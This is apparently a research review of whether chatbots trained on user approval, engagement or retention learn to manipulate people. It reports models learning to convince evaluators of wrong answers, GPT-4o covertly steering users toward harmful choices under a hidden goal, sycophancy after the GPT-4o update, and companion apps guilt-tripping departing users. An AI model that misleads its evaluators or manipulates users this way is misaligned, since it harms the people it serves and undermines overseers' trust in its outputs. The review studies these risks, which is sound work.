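
Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded how people played a game under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict a player's next move from the moves so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the adversary, to steer this network towards a chosen behaviour. Training the adversary on people from the start would have required far too many games. Finally, the adversary played against new people, while the network followed each person's moves and passed a running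 summary to the adversary.

In the first game, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice was rewarded. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards and the 76.4% it had achieved against the network. It rewarded the target square generously at the start, then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

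In the second game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game is the most relevant to incremental manipulation. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to give back. Its reward was the total it kept. It learned to start with high repayments, then cut them sharply and return nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid as much as 75% to encourage them. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than an opponent that repaid at random, though slightly less than it had earned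 from the network.

The early repayments work like the convincer in Maurer's confidence schemes, because people who have just received a generous repayment tend to invest more. Nobody told the adversary to build trust, so this is good evidence that an agent can learn a preparatory move from a model of people and then use it successfully on people. The move is not necessarily harmful, since another version that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to equalize the players' earnings also built trust by repaying generously in the early rounds.

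But the adversary chose among only five possible repayments and sent no messages, whereas a chatbot has to find its preparatory turns among all the things it could write. The result also depended on having a good model of the players. The researchers trained another adversary for the game with two squares against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. It steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people only 58.1% of the time.

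### Convincing people of wrong answers

People who judge a language model's answers can also be exploited. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and had people evaluate answers the models gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

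The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One imitated human judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed two simple tests, because they had noticed people mostly check programs this way.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
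|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so carelessness does not explain the result.

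Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined that study's code and found serious problems. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't assess whether answers were correct. When they fixed these problems for the general reward and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

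The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they tested only one of the three settings. The newer model also stopped exploiting the reward when they restored the cut passages, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The critics add in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, that they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replies that such cuts are common in popular training software. The team withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long article.

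I think the critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the claim about transfer to real people much less. However artificial the training was, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers afterwards, even though the reward came from a reward model or automatic tests rather than from them.

The conditions that the critics call a bug are also normal in some conversations. When Nora complains about her sister, neither the chatbot nor a rater has heard the sister's side. A reward model can score how understanding the reply sounds, but not whether the advice is right. The experiment involved only single answers, though, so there was no opportunity to influence an evaluator gradually.

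### Choosing the most persuasive next reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on longer exchanges, involving 76,977 British adults. Most participants discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their mind, in conversations that averaged seven turns. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

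Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At every turn the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

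Training the Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations worked less well. The effect grew by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

With the reward model, the Llama models made about one more factual claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had rewarded inaccuracy, and the drop was probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

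People who talked to GPT-4o without the reward model still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect a month later.

Choosing the best of 12 replies is different from planning a conversation. The reward model was trained on opinions at the end of conversations, so its scores could to some extent predict a reply's later effects. A friendly question that persuades nobody by itself could still score well if such questions had tended to precede a change of mind. But the prediction depends on the rest of the conversation going as conversations in the training data did.

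The earlier example with two turns shows why this matters. Suppose γ is 1, and in past conversations the chatbot exploited a fraction $p$ of trusting users and helped everyone else. A reward model trained on those conversations would predict a total of 2 for helping a guarded user. For bonding with the user, it would predict

$$0.6 + 2p + (1-p) = 1.6 + p.$$

The chatbot would therefore choose to bond only if it already exploited more than 40% of trusting users. A planner would bond even if $p$ were 0, because its plan would include exploiting the user next, for a total of 2.6. Reinforcement learning can arrive at the same strategy by repeatedly changing the agent, collecting new conversations and updating the predictions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model once and used it only to select replies, so their result is weak evidence about how persuasive a planned conversation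 could be.

They also found evidence that patient preparation is not always the most effective approach. Instructing a model to use deep canvassing, which involves listening to people's experiences before making a case, was less effective than telling it to be persuasive. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. The persuader that Liu and colleagues trained did learn to start with questions, but it practised on simulated listeners who resisted pressure. People who spend a few minutes on a political survey may behave differently from those listeners, and from someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

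### Giving the model a hidden goal

The political persuaders argued for a position that participants could see. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a hidden position to argue for. They randomly assigned 233 people to hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase had a low initial price but a subscription whose cost eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

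Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. One assistant had instructions to help. Another had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three knew the participant's personality traits.

| Decisions | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
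|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The percentages show how often people switched to a harmful option. Two cells contain two figures because the paper's results section and abstract give different numbers, but the effect is large either way. The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates, presumably because GPT-4o had already learned enough about manipulation from its training data.

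Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In conversations about purchases, 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, not significantly different from the figure for the helpful assistant.

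This trial is good evidence that a chatbot can influence people covertly within one conversation. It does not show that training with a reward would teach a chatbot to do so, because these chatbots got their goal from the prompt. The comparison also exaggerates the harm somewhat, since the helpful assistant often moved people towards the good option, and part of the gap reflects its help rather than the other chatbots' manipulation. The choices were also hypothetical, so no participant would actually buy the fitness tracker or lose the friend.

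Sabour and colleagues compared ratings only before and after each conversation, so the assistants could have worn people down over ten turns or succeeded with the first message.

### When people change their minds

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured how people's opinions changed during a conversation. In the standard version, a person rated their agreement with a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side over four turns, and the person rated the claim again after each reply. The conversations changed people's opinions more than conversations about an unrelated topic did. The same was true when people chose a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job.

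The researchers sorted 84 of these sequences into two groups. The 44 people in the first group hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. They moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted partway back and settled.

Real people changed their opinions mostly early in the conversation, then partly drifted back during later messages. In the greedy-drift example and with *ToMAP*'s simulated listener, by contrast, each message moves the listener a little further. An agent rewarded for a real person's final opinion might do best to open strongly and then keep the person from drifting back, or to stop talking sooner.

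The evidence is limited. The sorting method finds groups even where people differ only by degree, and Moore and colleagues say that the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall. Answering the same question after each message may also have made people's answers more stable. GPT-5 was not trained to spread its influence over a conversation, so its results don't show the most a planner could achieve. Four turns of debate also leave no time for the affection, isolation or losses that make the human schemes work, so testing whether those build up would require month-long trials.

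Moore and colleagues also tested whether a language model asked to play a listener changes its mind as people do, and found that it does not. They compared GPT-5 with a persuader that sent the same sentence every turn, stating only that the claim was true or that it was false. The simulated listener changed its opinion more in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. In an extreme case, repetition changed its opinion by 89 points, while GPT-5 changed it by less than one.

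A later simulator keeps an explicit record of the listener's related beliefs. Someone's view of social media might depend, for example, on whether they think short videos reduce attention span. Each message changes some of these beliefs, and the changes spread to the others by the rules of probability. A language model is used only to translate the messages into evidence and write the listener's replies. This simulator resisted persuasion by mere repetition. Another language model rated how human the listeners seemed, giving this simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the ordinary simulated listener about 64. However, the new simulator was only slightly better at predicting what particular people would end up believing, and it leaves out trust in the persuader.

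The choice of simulated listener can change which strategy looks best. When the researchers ranked five leading language models and the crude persuader, which simply repeats itself, the crude persuader came second of six with the ordinary simulated listener and last with the new one. An agent trained on the ordinary listener might therefore learn to repeat itself, which would look highly manipulative in the simulation but would bore real people.

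### Whether training on simulated users carries over

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured transfer from simulated to real users directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, although their assistants learned to be helpful rather than persuasive. They trained copies of the same assistant in conversations of up to five turns, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to talk to the resulting assistants and choose between them.

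The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards in simulation but did no better with people, who preferred it to the untrained version 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained version. In a separate automated test, a larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, but a larger simulator based on real users did.

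This agrees with what Dezfouli and colleagues found in a much simpler setting, where a strategy carried over to real people if the agent had learned it from a good model of human choices. It also suggests a reason to doubt that the behavior of many agents trained on simulated approval would carry over. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users gave more positive feedback than real ones, and that more capable models were not generally more realistic. A chatbot trained on such users may learn to give harmful replies because the simulated users approve of them, even though most people would not. This matters less for the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, which needs only a few susceptible users.

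Results from simulated users sometimes carry over to real people. El and Zou's trained sales pitches did about as well with people as with the simulated audience, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be a useful, inexpensive substitute for people when researchers evaluate assistants. Simulators can also make a method look worse than it is. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a system to persuade residents to leave their homes during a wildfire. The system chooses a conversational style at each turn, and in training it was rewarded only when a resident agreed to go. It persuaded 63% of simulated residents, the lowest rate of three methods, but 79% of residents played by people, the highest. This reversal could easily be chance, because with people the system succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 for a language model that had no special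 training. The participants were also playing a role, and none had a house in danger.

Errors in a simulator probably matter more for a long scheme than for a single trick. Suppose a simulator predicts a person's reaction to each message correctly 80% of the time, and one wrong prediction ruins the scheme. A one-message trick would then work 80% of the time, but a five-step scheme would work only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). An agent that adjusts to each person's reactions, as the adversary in the trust game did, would fail less often. Training on more varied listeners may also help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on simulated judges with different biases, such as clinging to a first impression. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models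 trained only on perfectly rational judges, though the researchers tested them only on other language models.

If manipulation learned on simulated users fails to work on real people, that failure offers only limited protection. A company that stores its users' conversations already has the data to build a realistic simulator, and an agent that learns from those users' reactions doesn't need a simulator.

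## Chatbots trained on approval and engagement

Several companies have described using their users' reactions to shape a chatbot. Some used signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, and others used signs of engagement, such as sending another message or coming back a week later. Training on these two kinds of signal can produce opposite habits. Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts and found that it said goodbye too often, while several companion apps try to stop users from leaving when they say goodbye.

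### XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in 2014, and by July 2018 it had attracted 660 million users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, write that they wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with it. They measured success by the expected number of conversation turns per session, averaged over millions of users and a long period, typically one to six months. They chose a long period because some tricks work only briefly. For example, a chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means, but few people will want to talk to it again.

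Zhou and colleagues describe chatting as a Markov decision process with two levels. An upper policy chooses a skill, such as discussing music or comforting the user, and a lower policy chooses the reply. The reward is the number of turns. In practice, classifiers and keyword rules chose the skill, designers wrote many of the lower policies by hand, and XiaoIce retrieved 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. The team improved the system by trial and error, comparing versions on live users, rather than by training one policy to maximize the reward.

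XiaoIce's average session grew from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016. The team's user study found an average of 9 turns in conversations between people. XiaoIce also gained image and voice features during those years, so the growth can't be attributed to any one change. A month-long live test measured the effect of one component, which changed the subject when XiaoIce had little to say or the user seemed bored. The component added half a turn per session to ordinary chat. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wrote "Ah! Boring" and then "Okay, I am going to bed". XiaoIce brought up a song, and the user stayed to discuss concert tickets.

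But long conversations don't require a gradual strategy. Microsoft built Zo, a chatbot for North America, from the same technology. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) reports that people had conversations of hundreds of turns with Zo, although it remembered little more than a few keywords from earlier turns. Zo could hardly have built on what a user had told it an hour before.

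Chai, an app on which people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, used engagement more directly to choose its chatbot's replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method involves no reinforcement learning, because it doesn't change the chatbot itself. Hackenburg and colleagues later used the same method for political persuasion.

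The reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%, according to the paper's abstract, and by about 51% and 37% in two of the experiments the paper describes in detail. It worked best when a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, and requiring four or eight did not help further. Conversation length also depended on more than the content of the replies, since an extra delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

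Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for thirty days to find out which prediction best brought them back. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

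The abstract attributes the 30% increase in retention to the 70% increase in conversation length, but the chatbot that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. In this test, the chatbot that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. A user may keep writing because a reply was confusing or provoking, whereas asking for a different reply fairly clearly signals dissatisfaction. This fits the earlier argument that a longer horizon can discourage tricks that users come to resent. However, Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, so we can't tell whether the replies that brought people back were more enjoyable or more manipulative.

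They described choosing among replies as a first step towards reinforcement learning. They also planned a "fly-wheel" that would keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. This change would be significant because repeated retraining can lead to planned strategies that may not arise from choosing among replies with a fixed reward model.

### Meta's training on hearts

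Users of the Meta AI chatbot add a heart to about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. The model predicted whether a new reply would receive a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation.

The Meta team then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a combination of three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions of the model. In training, the model repeatedly wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one with the best score. The hearts reward counted only the heart that the reply itself was likely to receive, so the horizon was one turn. The team tested each version on live users with at least a million prompts.

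| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The version with the largest increase in hearts, 28%, scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That version was also slightly less safe, probably in part because users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse.

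The heart-trained versions became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These versions also began to end conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot responds to a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish.

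Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A question such as "What's on your mind?" may lead to a reply that gets a heart, but it is less likely to get one itself. It therefore resembles a preparatory turn, which the earlier analysis predicts will become rarer under a reward with a one-turn horizon. However, the model may simply have been imitating the closing messages that users liked.

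The team chose hearts partly because of their link to retention. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of messages given hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the user had written. This correlation may not be causal, since people who enjoy a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return. The live test raised the share of messages given hearts only from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds of returning would rise by only about 0.02%.

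The experiment therefore shows the effects of training on approval, but almost nothing about training on retention. Han and colleagues at Meta suggest exploring retention and trust as signals next, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI completed the release of its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal and made other changes, including to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish how heavily it weighted the thumbs data, so we can't compare the strength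 of that signal with that of Meta's hearts.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a model that has learned to win approval through flattery will do well in them. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on users with malicious aims. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

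Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. It promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its longer analysis, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

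In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The company wrote that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about how long they stay. But it does pay attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

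Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction does little about influence that users never notice. If Nora came to depend on her chatbot, she might return every day and report that she was very satisfied. OpenAI says it monitors return visits. This is different from using them as a reward, but a company can also use a number it monitors to choose between versions of a model.

Besides thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies also shaped GPT-4o. The web page *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that attributes much of the model's appeal to training on these choices, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. According to people involved in the training, OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization". This signal also had a short horizon, because users were comparing single replies. The *Journal*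 adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to such signals in a memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) dates the memo to December 2025, so the company's interest in user signals seems to have outlasted the rollback.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they usually benefit when users stay longer. Julian De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, told the Harvard Gazette in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that users who say goodbye to such an app voluntarily signal that they are about to leave, which makes that moment tempting to exploit.

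*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when users say goodbye. It first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

To test the apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a prewritten farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app, and two people independently checked each one for emotional manipulation. The abstract calls the messages "real farewells", but no actual user was trying to leave.

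The share of manipulative responses was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other responses made the chatbot sound hurt, pressed the user for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In some, the character grabbed the user by the arm.

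The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative responses. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the responses in an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

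| Response to the farewell | Average time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

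The largest effect, which the researchers summarize as up to 14 times as much engagement, is less dramatic than it sounds because people who received a neutral goodbye sent only about a quarter of a message on average. Still, every tactic increased engagement, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity kept people talking when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, while anger led them to write back after the other tactics. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were still polite to the chatbot.

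These tactics did not require a relationship with the user. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The hint therefore works in a single turn and is not incremental manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether months of affection would make a guilt trip more effective, but they consider it possible.

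A chatbot rewarded for the next few minutes could learn any of the tactics in the table. Rewarding it for return visits instead could teach it to drop the begging and grabbing, which made people want to quit, and keep the hint, which held them longest without increasing their intention to quit. Its behaviour would look better but still work against what users had just said they wanted. However, the participants who rated their intention to quit had only read about a fictional app, and they might react differently if they got the hint every evening.

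The audit shows how the apps behave, but not that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it comes from optimization, developers' instructions or side effects of further training. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply may reflect how the character was written. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, even though Irvine and colleagues had described its engagement reward model two years earlier. This is weak evidence against a simple link between engagement training and the behaviour, since the app may have changed after that description.

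Imitation is another possible explanation. In one conversation reproduced by Zhou and colleagues, a user says good night, XiaoIce replies that it is not sleepy yet, and the conversation continues. People say such things to each other, and XiaoIce drew on human conversations as well as its own. To find out what engagement training contributes, researchers would have to compare how the same model, playing the same character, responds to farewells before and after the training.

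### How close practice comes to training on retention

The documented systems differ in how far into the future their signals extend and how developers used them. Ash, the mental-health chatbot that Zhu and colleagues described in 2026, comes closest to learning from user retention.

| System | Signal | How far ahead it looks | What developers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | Turns per session | A whole session, averaged over months | Compared versions |
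| Chai | Further messages and requests for a different reply | About two messages | Chose among four replies |
| Meta AI | Hearts | One reply | Trained the model |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs and choices between replies | One reply | Trained the model |
| Ash | Predicted behaviour, including return visits | From the next few messages to several days | Trained the model |

Training directly on who returns after a month would be difficult. Chai's researchers assigned at least 10,000 new users to each group, yet their estimates of how a reward model changed retention still had a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points. If a company needs that many people to measure the effect of a whole reward model, it can't measure the effect of one message by waiting to see who comes back. It needs a second model that predicts return visits from each reply, which is how Ash's developers solved the problem.

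Unlike heart and thumbs ratings, such predictions directly reward replies for bringing people back days later. But they are based on how earlier versions of the chatbot behaved, so the chatbot would still need repeated rounds of retraining to learn a new long-term scheme.

Companies already have the parts of a training loop that would optimize a chatbot's whole relationship with a user over weeks or months. Chai has compared reward models by their effect on thirty-day retention, Meta has trained on live users' reactions, and Ash has learned from predicted return visits. No published account describes reinforcement learning that repeatedly optimizes the whole relationship, but companies choose what to publish, so their practice may be further along. In the documented cases, the longest horizons mostly appear when people choose between versions of a chatbot, and the strongest training uses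 signals about a single reply. Current training is therefore more likely to produce sycophancy and greedy drift than a planned scheme lasting several weeks.

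## What repeated conversations do to users

Greedy drift matters only if a chatbot's small effects on a person last or add up over weeks. Single-session persuasion trials can't measure this, so researchers have followed users for a month or a year, or read transcripts of very long conversations. When there is escalation, it also matters whether the user or the chatbot leads it.

Researchers often can't tell from a transcript how much the chatbot contributed to an escalation. Suppose a user and a chatbot take turns describing the user's genius, and each message makes a claim one point stronger than the one before. After 20 messages, the claim has grown by 20 points. If either of them had only repeated the other's last claim, it would have grown by 10. Real messages aren't scored this way, and a user may go one step further only because the chatbot approved of the previous step. To find out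 what the chatbot contributes, researchers have to change the chatbot and keep everything else the same.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made versions of one Llama model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, wrote as if they had feelings and a past, and disclosed more about themselves as the conversation went on. The relationship-avoiding versions were formal and cold.

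The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes its replies warmer when added to its internal calculations. A multiplier, λ, sets how strongly the vector is applied. The model is warmest at λ = 1, behaves as usual at λ = 0, and is coldest at λ = −1, where the vector is subtracted. The researchers used steering rather than a prompt because users can talk a prompted model out of its style. In simulated tests, users' requests to change style hardly affected the steered model.

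Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to a topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy), and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking version with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100.

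| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with warm models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with warm models |
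| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after the month |

People who had a warm model therefore enjoyed it less over time but became sadder about stopping. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking from wanting, which also occurs in addiction. They sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the model more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. The increase was one person in 11 when they compared a warm model and emotional topics with a cold model and political topics.

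Both trends are smaller than they may sound. The engagement gap shrank by seven points out of 100, but about half of that was because people found the cold models more engaging over time, and the warm models lost only about three points. The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. Sadness about a final goodbye is different from growing sadder each week, and because each person gave only four weekly answers, the last one strongly affects their individual trend. These doubts affect how to interpret the trends but don't undermine the comparison between warm and cold models, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

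Of the five doses, λ = 0.5 produced the highest ratings for engagement, the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship. λ = 1 put people off, perhaps because the model wrote too much about feelings and experiences that they knew it didn't have. Kirk and colleagues also had another language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose over that period, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28.

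Enjoyment and attachment peaked at the same dose, so a developer who trained a chatbot only on immediate approval would move it towards the warmth that also creates the most attachment, even without rewarding attachment. The developer would also overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, since the gap was widest in the first session.

A month of conversations with a warm model had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one. The warm model slightly improved their mood just after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues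 therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than directly causing harm, but they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

Memory made little difference. Participants noticed when the model remembered them and saw it as slightly more like a friend, but they did not like it more or feel more or less healthy. Warm models without a memory even seemed more personalized than cold ones. Nora might have grown fond of her chatbot even if it had not kept notes.

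We can conclude from this trial that the model's behaviour caused the differences between the groups. The trial can't show a chatbot driving an escalation, because the model's level of warmth stayed the same for each participant all month. Anything that grew over time must have been people's response to that constant level. An agent trained over a long horizon could instead adjust its warmth to each person. The researchers also fixed the number of sessions and paid people to attend, so nobody could act on a growing desire to talk to the model by using it more.

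### Companion users a year later

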